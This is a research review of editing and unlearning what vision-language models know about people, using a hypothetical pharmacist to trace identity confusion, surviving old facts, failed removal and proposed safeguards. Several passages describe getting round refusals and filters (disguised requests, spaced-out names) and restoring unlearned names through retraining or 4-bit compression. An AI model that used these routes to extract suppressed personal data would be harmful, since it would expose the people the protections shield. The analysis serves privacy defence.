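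## Whether a corrected name is really corrected

Even an honest correction can leave a model with false information about the person it should help. Suppose a model calls Nora Velling "Petra Lomond", and a developer edits it to give Nora's name for her photo. If the edit changed only the name, a user who asks what the woman in the photo is known for might still read about Petra's fraud conviction. Nora would then be worse off than before the edit, because the conviction would appear beside her real name.

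Whether this happens matters most to people who see editing as a remedy. The experiments suggest that it does happen in older models, but the evidence for current models is thinner.

### A correction that changes the wrong answer

Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes a photo of Donald Trump for one of Joe Biden. A developer edits the model so that it answers "Trump" for the photo. But when someone then asks for Biden's full name in text alone, the model also answers "Trump", an error called identity confusion. In Nora's case, someone who typed "Who is Petra Lomond?" could get the answer "Nora Velling" without ever having seen a photo of Nora.

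To measure this, the researchers built EC-Bench, a set of 1,545 edits adapted from VLKEB. Each edit gives an image i, which the model links to an entity e, the name of another entity, e\*. One edit renames a photo of the actor Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten". A good edit would remove the link between i and e, create one between i and e\*, and leave e and e\* as separate as before, and EC-Bench has a probe for each of these.

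- The identity confusion probe asks in text, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" If the model answers "Joseph Cotten", the edit has mixed up the two men.
- The old binding probe shows the photo and asks which role made the man famous, Joe Friday or Holly Martins. Joe Friday was Webb's role, so choosing it means the model still treats the photo as Webb. Asking for his name would not reveal this, because the name is what the edit changed.
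- The new binding probe shows the photo and asks an open question about Cotten, such as where he died.

Wu and colleagues tried six editing methods on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. The table gives the scores for LLaVA-1.5. KE is an earlier method that, like MEND, trains a network to predict weight changes.

| Method | New name for the edited photo | New name in text questions about the old entity | Old entity's fact chosen from the photo | New entity's facts given from the photo |
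|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning (last language layer) | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning (vision side) | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning the last language layer reached 99.4% efficacy on the usual test, but it also raised confusion from 26.1 to 99.1, so the model gave the new name almost every time a text question mentioned the old entity. It also chose the old entity's fact 72.3% of the time, and it did slightly worse on the new entity's facts than before the edit. MEND left the old facts almost unchanged. The other three models showed the same pattern. Every method that did not edit the vision side raised confusion to at least 53.6, from between 24.7 and 31.8 in the unedited models.

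### How to read the scores

Nothing should lead an unedited model to call Jack Webb "Joseph Cotten", but the confusion score is already 26.1 before any edit because of how EC-Bench scores answers. Models produce an answer in small pieces called tokens. EC-Bench supplies the correct earlier tokens before asking for each new one, and the score is the share of tokens the model gets right. Once the test has supplied the beginning of "Joseph Cotten", even an unedited model may be able to finish the surname. Some new answers also share words with the old ones. When an edit renames County Tipperary "County Waterford", the model gets credit for "County" whichever county it would have named.

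The rise of 73 points is therefore more informative than the 99.1 itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that supplying the correct tokens, known as teacher forcing, inflated the success of every editing method it tested on text models, and that of the weakest methods most. This is a reason to distrust the middling scores in the table more than those near 100, since a model that gets nearly every token right can gain little from partial credit.

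The old binding probe has a different flaw. The old entity's fact is always option A, so a model that tends to answer "A" would appear to retain the old entity. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50. The tendency to answer "A" can't explain why IKE lowered the score to 45.4 on the same questions, but it may account for part of the unedited model's 92.2.

A larger gap is that the confusion probe asks only about the old entity. Its questions closely resemble the one used for the edit, with "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becoming "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", so an edited model might answer "Joseph Cotten" whichever actor the question named. Asking about a third actor would show whether the model confuses these two men or gives the new name more generally, but EC-Bench has no such question. The general error would be worse for Nora, because the model would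 give her name in answer to questions about many people.

All four models date from 2023. The edits are counterfactual, meaning that they replace a right name with a wrong one, whereas an honest correction does the reverse. The model's link to a wrong name may be weaker and easier to change, so the scores could overstate the problem for honest corrections. The benchmark also mixes people with films, bands, flags and places, and the main results do not separate them.

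### Why the old facts survive

A good explanation is that many VLMs identify the person in a picture too late to make full use of the layers that retrieve facts. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to either the written name or the picture and measured which parts of the model mattered most to a correct answer. In text models, these were the early layers, as they process the name, and the middle-to-late layers, at the end of the question. With pictures, only the middle-to-late layers stood out in the three LLaVA models they examined, while both sets of layers did in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

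They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal state to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the classifier did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen it did well from the start. The test used everyday objects, so applying the result to faces is an inference, though nothing in the explanation is specific to objects.

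Most editing methods change the model late in this process. On LLaVA, Wu and colleagues' default fine-tuning altered only the last of the 32 language layers, and MEND altered the last three. By then the model has already identified Jack Webb and begun to recall facts about him. The simplest way for the edit to produce the required answer is to replace "Jack Webb" with "Joseph Cotten" just before the output. A text question about Webb reaches the same layers with Webb already identified, so it gets the same substitution. A question about the man's famous role doesn't require his name, so the answer stays the same.

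Wu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaVA at different depths. Confusion stayed fairly flat across the first few layers, rose in the middle and came close to 100% in the deepest ones. Only the location of the edit changed, so this is strong evidence that location matters. The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker, because late layers also control how answers are worded, and editing them might make the model generally more likely to repeat the new name.

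Newer models recognize the subject of a picture earlier, but that doesn't necessarily help. If Gemma identifies the woman in the photo as Petra in its first layers, it can also recall her conviction early, and a late edit to the name would again come after the model has recalled the facts about her.

### Honest corrections on newer models

The closest test of well-meant edits on newer models concerns dishes, festivals and musical instruments. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) edited Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, giving each model the right names for things it had failed to recognize. For example, they replaced a model's wrong name for an instrument with the correct one, nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. They made between 796 and 871 such corrections per model.

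Every method corrected the name on at least 84% of the trained photos, and most did so on nearly all of them. But the edited models scored between 8% and 28% on further questions, such as where people play "this wind instrument" at weddings. In a sample of answers from before and after editing, between 77% and 88% had not changed, and the edits had damaged about as many of the rest as they had corrected.

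Missing knowledge explains part of this gap. Before any edit, Gemma 3 12B correctly answered only 43% of the factual questions even when the questions named the thing in text, so correcting the name could not have brought the score near 100%. Late editing may explain some of the remaining gap, as Nikandrou and colleagues suggest, since most of the methods changed the second half of the language model. But fine-tuning the connector between the vision encoder and the language model, which comes before all the language layers, raised the score by only 2 to 5 points over fine-tuning the last language layer.

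An unchanged answer about a nadaswaram means that the model still lacks the right information, but with Nora it could mean that the model still describes a fraudster. The study included no people and did not test for identity confusion, so extending its result to her is an inference. It does show that a newer model can accept a true correction to a name without changing much else it says about the picture.

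Corrections also interfere with each other. After a long series of corrections made by fine-tuning its last layer, the smaller Qwen3-VL gave the right name for 54% of the most recent quarter of them but only 19% of the earliest quarter. If a company handled complaints this way, Nora's correction might fail once it had dealt with the complaints that came after hers.

### No good place to edit

If late edits cause confusion, a developer could edit earlier or change the vision side instead. The next table shows how these changes affected LLaVA-1.5. The last column gives the share of the answer that stayed the same when the model saw a picture of something else.

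| Where the edit goes | New name for the edited photo | Confusion in text | New entity's facts from the photo | Other pictures' answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 99.4 | 99.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, an early layer | 99.5 | 45.1 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
| MEND, last three layers | 99.0 | 97.2 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| MEND, middle layers | 98.6 | 59.7 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
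| MEND, vision side | 70.7 | 26.1 | 54.3 | 48.1 |

Editing the vision side leaves confusion at 26.1, the same as in the unedited model, because a question without a picture never passes through the part that changed. But after fine-tuning on the vision side, only 18.8% of the answers about other pictures stayed the same. The developer has left the model's text-only answers about Petra unchanged but may have changed what it says about many other people's photos.

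Of the six, MEND on the middle layers changed the answers about other pictures least, preserving 97.2% of them. But the edited model's confusion score was more than twice that of the unedited model, and it selected the old entity's fact 92.6% of the time, as often as before the edit.

The locality column poorly predicts how an edit would affect people who look like Nora. Wu and colleagues describe its pictures as visually similar to the edited one, but the picture paired with the Jack Webb edit represents the University of Florida. The low scores show that edits change many other answers, but a changed answer doesn't necessarily contain the new name, so the scores don't measure how many strangers the model would call Joseph Cotten.

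Vision-side edits failed in a different way on the newer models. In Nikandrou and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the connector left 73% to 78% of answers about unrelated pictures unchanged, but the new name carried over to only 22% to 25% of other photos of the same thing. Those photos varied more than the ones in earlier benchmarks, which probably explains part of the difference. Nora's correction would then work for the picture she sent in but for few others.

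### Corrections that depend on the background

An edit meant as an honest correction can also attach the new name to the wrong part of the picture. In the bird study by Wang and colleagues, the fine-tuned model relied partly on the background. It was right about 81% of water birds in front of land, 20 points more than for those in front of water. A model that simply associated water with water birds would do better on the birds in front of water.

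The likely reason is that the researchers corrected only mistakes. The original model tended to misclassify water birds on land, so 190 of the 208 water birds used for editing had land backgrounds. Editing with those examples could train the model to answer "water" when it sees a land background. Any correction based on complaints has the same bias, because people complain about the photos the model got wrong.

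Suppose a model recognizes Nora in the street but misnames her whenever she stands at her pharmacy counter. The photos in her complaint would all show shelves and a white coat, so correcting the model with them could lead it to give her name to other pharmacists. This extrapolates from a result about birds to faces, and from 500 consecutive edits to a few. It is still plausible, because the unedited CLIP model that Webster and Furon tested with cropped photos also relied heavily on what surrounded the face.

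Wang and colleagues found that masking the background of the test photos raised accuracy by about 3 points for fine-tuning and about 9 for LiveEdit, a method that adjusts the model's internal states. Their own method, VICE, also helped. It leaves the model unchanged and stores each edit in an external memory with a written summary of the relevant visual evidence. It scored 93% overall and 89% on its weakest combination of bird and background.

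Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, measured how often a successful edit applies where it should and nowhere else. They looked only at edits to LLaVA-1.5 that worked on the original request. Of these, 62.2% also worked on reworded questions and other pictures without disturbing anything else. Another 28.6% failed to carry over, 7.2% affected unrelated questions, and 2.0% had both problems. The figures come from one editing method and depend on the researchers' cutoffs, but more than a third of the edits that looked successful had a fault that testing only the original question would miss.

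### When text, photos and drawings disagree

If a developer corrects the name a model gives to Nora's photo, text answers about Petra should stay the same. A corrected fact about Nora, however, should appear whether the user types her name or uploads her picture. Zhang and colleagues require this kind of consistency in MC-MKE. Some edits fail the requirement by changing too much, as in identity confusion, and others by changing too little.

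Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, corrected facts using a picture and text together, then asked for the same facts in text alone. LLaVA-1.5 edited with SERAC gave the new fact 99.6% of the time with the picture and 26.6% without it. If a developer removed a false conviction from the model's answers about Nora in this way, a landlord who typed her name without a photo could still read about it.

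The researchers suggest that the models store the text and picture routes to a fact separately. In InstructBLIP, another VLM from 2023, the neurons that contributed most to text-only answers barely overlapped with those that contributed most to picture-based answers, with an overlap of 0.022 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The separation was less sharp in Qwen-VL, where the overlap was around 0.3.

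Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 with a picture carried facts over to text with 99.7% success but badly disturbed unrelated answers. In this test, the model wrote its answers freely, without being given any correct tokens. Fine-tuning with a picture also changed answers to text-only questions in EC-Bench, so this result makes it more plausible that the near-total confusion found there would appear in ordinary use. Fu and colleagues got a better balance by editing the text and picture neurons in separate steps. After their edits, the model gave the new fact in 94% of text questions and 91% of picture questions, but its unrelated answers still changed considerably.

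The gap is wider in models that draw pictures as well as write. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited facts in three such models through text, then asked for drawings without mentioning the new fact. For example, after an edit saying that apples are blue, a consistent model would draw a blue apple. OmniGen2 gave the new answer in text for 92% of edits to relational facts such as occupations and locations, but only 13% of its drawings showed the change. Across all kinds of edits, the best result for drawings was 18.5%.

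Asking models to write out what they knew before drawing raised one model's score from 10% to 28%, but another's only from 18.5% to 19.3%. Gao and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this gap to build a model that states one thing and draws another. This mismatch could also happen by accident. A model that has stopped calling Nora a convict in text might still draw her in a prison uniform if it had connected her with prison before the edit. The study did not test people's faces, so this too is an inference.

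### Why rare mistakes outnumber correct names

Suppose an edit avoids all these faults, so that the model recognizes Nora in 95% of her photos and gives her name to only 0.1% of other people. These are generous assumptions. Now suppose a photo-sharing site runs the model on a million pictures of people, 100 of which show Nora.

The model names her correctly in 95 pictures. It also gives her name to 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 people. Of roughly 1,095 pictures labelled "Nora Velling", only 95 are of her, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of photos that show her, r the share of those the model gets right, and f the share of other photos it wrongly gives her name, then the share of namings that are correct is

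rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on where people use the model. At her own pharmacy, perhaps 200 of every 1,000 photos would show her. The same model would name her correctly in 190 of them and give her name to about one customer, so it would be right more than 99% of the time when it used her name. A correction that works well in the app her father uses could still mislead people on a site with millions of users.

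For 95% of the names the model gives on that site to be correct, it could misname only about five of the million people, or one in 200,000. Existing benchmarks can't detect errors that rare. EC-Bench has 1,193 pictures for checking other answers, spread over many edits. Even if a single edit passed all 1,193, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 400.

Measured error rates are also much higher than the assumed 0.1%. VICE, one of the more careful methods, wrongly applied a stored edit to 5.7% of unrelated picture questions in one benchmark. Those pictures were not portraits, and a wrongly applied edit doesn't always produce a wrong name. Even so, the rate would have to be far lower before a corrected name could be trusted on a large site.

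### A test that would settle the question

Wu and colleagues tested for identity confusion only on models from 2023, and Nikandrou and colleagues tested newer models but did not look for it. Researchers could test for it in current open-weight VLMs by finding real people whom the models misname and correcting the names. They could also replace correct names with false ones to see whether correcting a wrong name causes less confusion.

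After each edit, they would ask in text about the person whose name the model used to give, the newly named person, and someone unconnected to either. They would also show the models new photos with different backgrounds, ask for facts about the person shown, and let the models write freely. The scores on those facts are best compared with the model's score when a user types the person's name, because correcting the name linked to a face cannot supply facts the model never had.

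They should also run every test with and without written reasoning. A current model that first writes "This is Nora Velling" may then look up facts under that name, as it would for a typed question. The old facts could then disappear without a better editing method. Written reasoning helped most of the unedited models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, but none of these studies tested it on a VLM with a corrected name.

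Honest corrections would be safe enough to offer, at least for people who appear often in the photos, if confusion stayed within a point or two of the unedited level, the score for facts from photos came close to the typed-name score, and answers about similar-looking people hardly changed. If confusion still rose by tens of points wherever the developer made the edit, corrections would themselves spread misinformation, and a company would do better to withhold the wrong name than to replace it.

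From the evidence so far, it seems most likely that the model will give the right name, show little confusion after an early edit, and still repeat the old facts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those facts are. Nora might not mind much if the model had confused her with another pharmacist. But if it had confused her with Petra Lomond, attaching Nora's name to Lomond's conviction would be worse than making no correction.

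## Whether a person can be removed from a model

Current methods can often stop a model from answering the obvious question about someone, but the evidence that they remove information about that person from the model is much weaker. Removal seems safer than correction if a corrected name can leave a fraud conviction attached to Nora Velling's photo. People who see editing as a remedy also need removal to work, because a right to erasure has little value if the information can't be erased.

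### What there is to forget

A user who uploads a photo of Nora has already seen her face, so no change to the model can hide it from them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore argue, in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, that unlearning should not remove the model's ability to describe visible features, such as her hair or glasses. Removing that ability would protect nobody and would make the model worse at describing everyone else. The model should forget what the photo doesn't show, such as her name, address and medical history.

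The FIUBench benchmark pairs 400 computer-generated faces with invented personal details, health records and criminal histories. The researchers fine-tuned two VLMs on this data, then tried to make each model forget 20 of the people. For comparison, they trained a model on only the other 380 people to show what perfect removal would produce.

In the smaller VLM, running the training in reverse for the 20 people (gradient ascent) removed nearly all trace of them, but the model's overall usefulness score fell to 42.5, compared with 88.6 for a model that had never learned about these people. Training the VLM to refuse questions about them did less damage but left much of the information in the model. It scored 64.2 on a membership test, which uses a model's word probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on certain material, while the comparison model scored 12.3. Refusal training had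 hidden this information from the model's answers, which contained 7% of the expected keywords, compared with 13% for the comparison model.

Even perfect removal would not make Nora's face unrecognizable. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) makes this point about face-recognition networks, which learn to compare faces in general and can therefore match people who were never in their training data. Likewise, a VLM that had lost all its information about Nora could still match a new photo of her to a labelled one in its prompt.

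### Sixty invented people

An attacker who gets no answer to "Who is this?" can ask something else. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested several such routes in September 2026 with a benchmark called IDUnlearn-Bench. Starting from the invented profiles in *MultiPriv*, they built 60 synthetic people with 24 images each, including faces, fingerprints, personal documents and pictures linking one person to another. They fine-tuned VLMs on all 60, removed one or five of them, and tested the result with 4,860 probes, or 81 per person. The probes fall into four families, and for Nora they might look like this:

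- Attribute access: "What is Nora Velling's home address?" Some probes use a face or fingerprint in place of the name.
- Identity access: "Whose travel record is this?", with the name on the document masked.
- Identity binding: "Do these two photos show the same person?" This is a link between two pieces of evidence, not between a face and a name.
- Identity reconstruction: "Which of Nora's friends works as a nurse?" The model has to combine a relationship with another clue.

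The researchers tried seven methods on six open models. The table compares two of them after five people were removed from Qwen3-VL-4B. MMUnlearner changes only the weights that seem to matter much more for the removed people than for others, and the version shown here changes weights only in the language model. R2MU disrupts the internal states that a model produces while reasoning about unwanted material. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

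| Family | Removed people: before the model learned the profiles | Removed people: after it learned them | Removed people: after MMUnlearner | Removed people: after R2MU | Other people: after MMUnlearner | Other people: after R2MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 10.48 | 98.57 | 44.76 | 12.38 | 93.68 | 9.09 |
| Identity access | 20.91 | 70.00 | 49.09 | 20.91 | 69.50 | 21.24 |
| Identity binding | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 81.59 | 0.00 |
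| Identity reconstruction | 24.44 | 71.11 | 75.56 | 24.44 | 66.26 | 26.87 |

After MMUnlearner, the model correctly answered 94 of the 210 direct questions about the five people, down from 207, and kept most of its answers about the other 55 people. But its accuracy on the 45 reconstruction questions didn't fall. It went from 71.11% to 75.56%, a difference of two correct answers, which is too few to call an increase. Accuracy may have held up because deleting Nora's profile, for example, leaves her partner's profile in place, and that profile may still mention her.

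R2MU returned the model's knowledge of the five people almost exactly to its level before the model learned about them. It did the same for the other 55 people, for whom direct recall fell from 100% to 9%. R2MU's developers designed it for text-only models, and Sun and colleagues had to convert the picture questions into text to use it, so a version built for VLMs might be more selective.

When one person was removed instead of five, direct recall of that person fell to 24% with MMUnlearner, and the model answered only one of nine reconstruction questions correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that tests with one person make removal look easier than it is. But direct recall of the other people was also lower, at 69% compared with 94% when five people were removed together, so the method may simply have done more damage in the one-person test.

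The direction of a question also affects what can be recovered. Of the facts that could originally be retrieved from Qwen3-VL-4B in both directions, MMUnlearner left 40% retrievable by asking about the person, and all of them retrievable by asking which person the fact described. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lookup from fact to person disappeared instead. An attacker can also try more than one starting point. With Qwen3-VL-2B, a name recovered 25% of the eligible facts, a face 55% and a fingerprint 41%, while trying all three recovered 71%.

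Some of the surviving answers are less worrying than these figures suggest. Across 15 combinations of model and MMUnlearner version, gender remained available every time and nationality 83% of the time, but home addresses only 32% and ID numbers 31%. A model can often guess gender from a face, and medication is also easy to guess because the correct answer was "None" for 41 of the 60 people.

Three of the seven methods barely worked on Qwen3-VL-4B, leaving direct recall above 97%. This may be partly because of how they were tested. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two methods on LLaVA-1.5 reversed when they changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One method appeared to do nothing at the lower rate but easily outperformed the other at the higher rate. Sun and colleagues used one fixed rate for four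 of their methods, so a poor score is weak evidence that a method cannot work.

### Whether lowering one risk raises another

Sun and colleagues also claim that reducing one privacy risk can increase another. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the three versions of MMUnlearner cut direct recall of the removed people from 99% to between 32% and 42%, but identity binding scores for those people rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. If the higher binding scores reflect real knowledge, removal could make it easier for a stalker to confirm that two photos show Nora, even if the model no longer gives her address.

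But both items in every pair in the binding test came from the same person, so the right answer was always yes. A model that had become more likely to answer yes would score higher even if it had learned nothing more. Scores also rose for people who had not been removed, from 34% to between 54% and 74%, which fits this explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to every pair before it had learned anything about these people.

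One result fits the explanation less well. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the language-side version raised binding for the removed people from 65% to 77.5%, while binding for the others fell from 52% to 30%. A general tendency to answer yes more often would have raised both. The rise is only five answers out of 40, so it is weak evidence. Adding pairs that show two different people would settle the question, because a model that only answers yes more often would get those wrong.

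The experiments show that reducing one risk does not always reduce the others. A company that tested only whether its model still gave Nora's address could report success even if the model still named her from a masked document.

### Whether removed names come back

Removal is much less useful if someone can undo it. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real public figures by trying to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three men and keep seven others. Several methods that changed the whole model stopped it from naming almost anyone. MMUnlearner was more selective. After it was applied, the model never named the three men when asked who was in a photo, and it still named the other seven in 87% of their photos. But when the question named one of the three men and asked whether the photo showed him, the model still said yes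 41% of the time. Every photo in this test did show the named man, so a general tendency to answer yes may have inflated that figure.

Further training on photos of the removed men brought their names back with most removal methods, in some cases after very little training. General hints about a man's career also helped bring back names with some methods. Training on unrelated pictures did not. Lin and colleagues conclude that many methods hide knowledge instead of removing it.

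The retraining result is less alarming for privacy than it seems, because the researchers took the names for this training from the original model, and anyone who has that model doesn't need to recover them. Other attackers would have to supply the names themselves, which is much the same as inserting the person again. The greater danger is that training on Nora's name and face might also restore her address, which the attacker didn't know. Lin and colleagues did not test for this. They also had no comparison model that had never been trained on the men, so the experiment can't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or quickly learned the names anew.

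Work on other kinds of model makes it more plausible that knowledge remains hidden in a model after unlearning. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers and found that most left the supposedly deleted information in the middle layers. The researchers could restore this information by adjusting the model's internal states, without retraining.

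Names could also come back by accident. People often compress models to run on cheaper hardware by storing each weight with fewer bits. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found that compressing a text model to 4 bits could restore forgotten content even after the full-size model had passed an audit, while compression to 8 bits was harmless. In a similar test on another text model, reported in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), 4-bit compression recovered nothing, and only further training brought content back. The risk seems to depend on the model and the method. A company that removes Nora would need to check the compressed copies as well as the original.

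### Removal compared with refusals and filters

A company can also protect Nora by training the model to refuse questions about her or by adding a filter that blocks her name. These protections differ from removal mainly in who can undo them.

| Protection | What the model still holds about her | Who can undo it on a company's own service | Who can undo it on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
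| Refusal | Nearly everything | The company, and sometimes users with disguised requests | Anyone who retrains the model or finds a copy without refusals |
| Output filter | Everything | The company, and sometimes users who get an answer past it | Anyone, by running the model without the filter |
| Removal | Less, but often not nothing | The company, by restoring the old weights | Anyone with the original weights, and perhaps anyone with labelled photos |

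Training a model to refuse questions about a person can leave its knowledge of that person almost intact. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small text models on invented biographies, then taught them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. The models could still complete those people's biographies with at least 98% accuracy. The models had never seen the phrase "I don't know" before, so they probably memorized it as a stock reply, and larger models might behave differently. However, FIUBench gave a similar result for faces, where the membership test detected information that the refusals concealed.

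A company can turn on a filter on its own service within minutes, and turn it off if Nora runs for the council again. The filter fails if her name appears in a form it doesn't recognize, such as with spaces between the letters. The methods most like a filter in the survey by Lin and colleagues adjust a model's inputs or internal states while it runs. Lin and colleagues report that these methods are lightweight and flexible but may work for some questions and not for others. They did not test their own attacks on these methods, because the attacks needed a model with altered weights.

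When someone downloads an open-weight model, the only protections included are refusal and removal, and refusal is easier to strip out. Removal also has to happen before release, because a stalker who has already downloaded a model that recognizes Nora can keep using it.

For a service that a company controls, a filter probably protects Nora more reliably today than removal does, provided she trusts the company to keep it on. For a model that anyone can download, imperfect removal is still better than a refusal because it makes some of the information harder to extract.

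### People a model has known since its first training

FIUBench and IDUnlearn-Bench use people whom researchers added to a finished model by fine-tuning. Models learn about real people from web data during pre-training, the long first stage of training. Chew and colleagues compared the two cases on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same unlearning method and settings. Knowledge of invented faces collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of real faces faded much more slowly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) had reported a similar difference in a text model.

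Their explanation is partly mathematical. A company can always remove fine-tuned knowledge by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning, at no cost to anything the model knew then. For pre-trained knowledge there is no such earlier version. Let γ be how far the model's score on a person's facts has to fall, and let K be the most that this score can change for each unit of change in the weights. The weights then have to move by at least γ/K. If μ measures how quickly other knowledge deteriorates as the weights move, and ε₀ how quickly it could improve at first, the loss of other knowledge is at least

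μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K.

This is above zero when ε₀ is small enough. The loss grows roughly with the square of γ, so removing a person the model has learned well would harm its other knowledge more than removing one it has barely learned. The result assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms other knowledge at this rate. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption, so the formula is better used to explain why removal might harm other knowledge than to prove that it must.

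Their experiments with real subjects also found a gap between questions that show a picture and questions that give a name. They tested nine methods on 139 people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, always using new photos. A method called RMU cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score on multiple-choice questions with a picture from 89% to 2%, but the score stayed at 84% on questions with the name instead. These are averages over all four kinds of subject, so the figures for people alone may differ. Another method, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the subjects to be kept, removed more of the text knowledge but lowered the model's score on picture questions about the kept subjects from 87% to 57%.

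Partial removal like RMU's might be quite useful to Nora. A stranger who photographs her on a train has only her face, and the model would no longer connect it to anything. A former friend who knows her name could still ask the model for her address. The 2% score is suspiciously low, because guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model either no longer gives a usable answer or avoids the right one, and if it avoids the right one consistently, someone could use that to work out what it is.

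How often a person appears in the training data also affects how hard they are to remove. In one experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, text models were trained on some invented biographies ten times as often as others. After unlearning, the models failed most direct questions about both groups, but they still completed the frequent biographies about 20 points more accurately. Famous people are therefore likely to be harder to remove than the benchmarks suggest. Nora may be easier to remove than a celebrity, because the model may have learned little from her few campaign photos. She might also be easier to remove than the people in IDUnlearn-Bench, who each had about 167 training questions, but nobody has tested removal on people like her.

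Newer methods have not closed this gap. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports removing people without needing photos of anyone else, which would help a company that no longer has its training pictures. But its tests also used people the model had learned about through fine-tuning.

In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) provide the best basis for a more realistic test. They trained two CLIP models from scratch on about 400 million image-caption pairs, and gave one of them another 60,000 pairs that linked 774 invented people to details such as phone numbers and bank accounts. The other model shows how this one should behave after perfect removal. None of the nine removal methods they tried achieved that. Some damaged the model's general abilities, and some failed to remove the target facts. Others removed those facts but also weakened the links for people they were supposed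 to leave alone, and for other facts about the same person. Methods of this last kind would serve Nora poorly if she wanted the model to forget her address but not her candidacy. *SIEVE* (2026) studies this kind of selective request in VLMs.

A test for real people could use the same design with a full VLM. Researchers would choose public figures and volunteers with only a few photos online, then train one model with these people's pictures and pages in the web data and another without them. After removing the people from the first model, the researchers would run all four families of probes from IDUnlearn-Bench on both models, with mismatched pairs added. They would then compress both models and retrain them on the same few labelled photos. If the first model learned the names no faster than the second, and produced no private facts that were missing from the new photos, the removal had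 probably deleted the information about these people and not just hidden it.

Such a test would take a lot of computing power. Selvas-Sala and colleagues needed about 65 hours on 128 high-end chips for their CLIP models, and a full VLM would take more. Without the test, a company that tells Nora it has removed her can honestly claim only that its model did not correctly answer the questions the company tried.

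## Safeguards for editing what a model knows about people

A company can control who may request an edit, where to store it and which tests it must pass, even if it can't be sure the edit will work. Researchers have tested some of the technical safeguards, mostly on text models, but the case for rules about requests and consent is based on argument rather than experiments.

| Safeguard | Who could apply it | Evidence |
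|---|---|---|
| Rules on requests and consent | Companies that run or publish models | Proposal |
| Edits in an external memory | Companies that run models | Tested on VLMs, but not on private people |
| Separate software that decides whom to name | Companies that run models | Proposal |
| Acceptance test before use | Anyone who edits a model | Proposal, based on failures seen in experiments |
| Version records and signed weights | Publishers and hosting sites | Signing is well established for other files |
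| Detecting, tracing and reversing edits | Hosting sites and developers | Tested on text models |
| Altering photos before posting them | Photo owners and photo-sharing sites | Tested on three VLMs |

### Who may ask for an edit

The same software can make an edit that clears Nora Velling or one that defames her, so a company needs to know who is requesting the edit. If only the person in a photo could request one, a customer with a grudge couldn't insert her name and a rival candidate couldn't remove it. This rule wouldn't stop someone who edits a downloaded model, because he doesn't need anyone's permission.

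The proof required should depend on how much harm a false request could do. To have a wrong name suppressed, Nora should only have to prove that the face is hers, for example by taking a live picture for the company to compare with the photo in her complaint. To have her own name added, she should also have to prove that the name is hers. Adding a name should require more proof because the company can later restore a name it wrongly suppressed, but it can't make people forget a wrong name they have already read.

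A stalker could pass an identity check by submitting a faked video of someone, or a controlling partner could make someone request an edit they don't want. The check could also reject honest people who have no identity documents or whose faces have changed since their reference photo was taken. It also gives the company another picture of the person's face, which the company should delete once it has decided on the request.

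Someone who is being stalked may need help before anyone can check their documents. The company that runs the model could hide the person's name at once and restore it if the request turns out to be false. A political rival could abuse this to hide a candidate's name in the last week of a campaign, so requests about candidates and officeholders should get a quick human review first.

Adding a private person's name to a model should require that person's consent, even if somebody else took or owns the photo. Consent should be for a particular use, since Nora might agree to be in her father's app but not in a chatbot that any stranger can open. She should also be able to withdraw her consent easily.

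Public figures need a different rule. A mayor shouldn't be able to remove her name from photos of council meetings, but she could reasonably object if a model gave out her home address. When information is true, the company could ask whether it concerns the person's public role and whether users have a good reason to want it. False information doesn't need this test, because the public doesn't benefit when a model calls an honest mayor a fraudster. Nora would count as a public figure in her campaign photos, but probably not in a picture taken at the pharmacy five years later.

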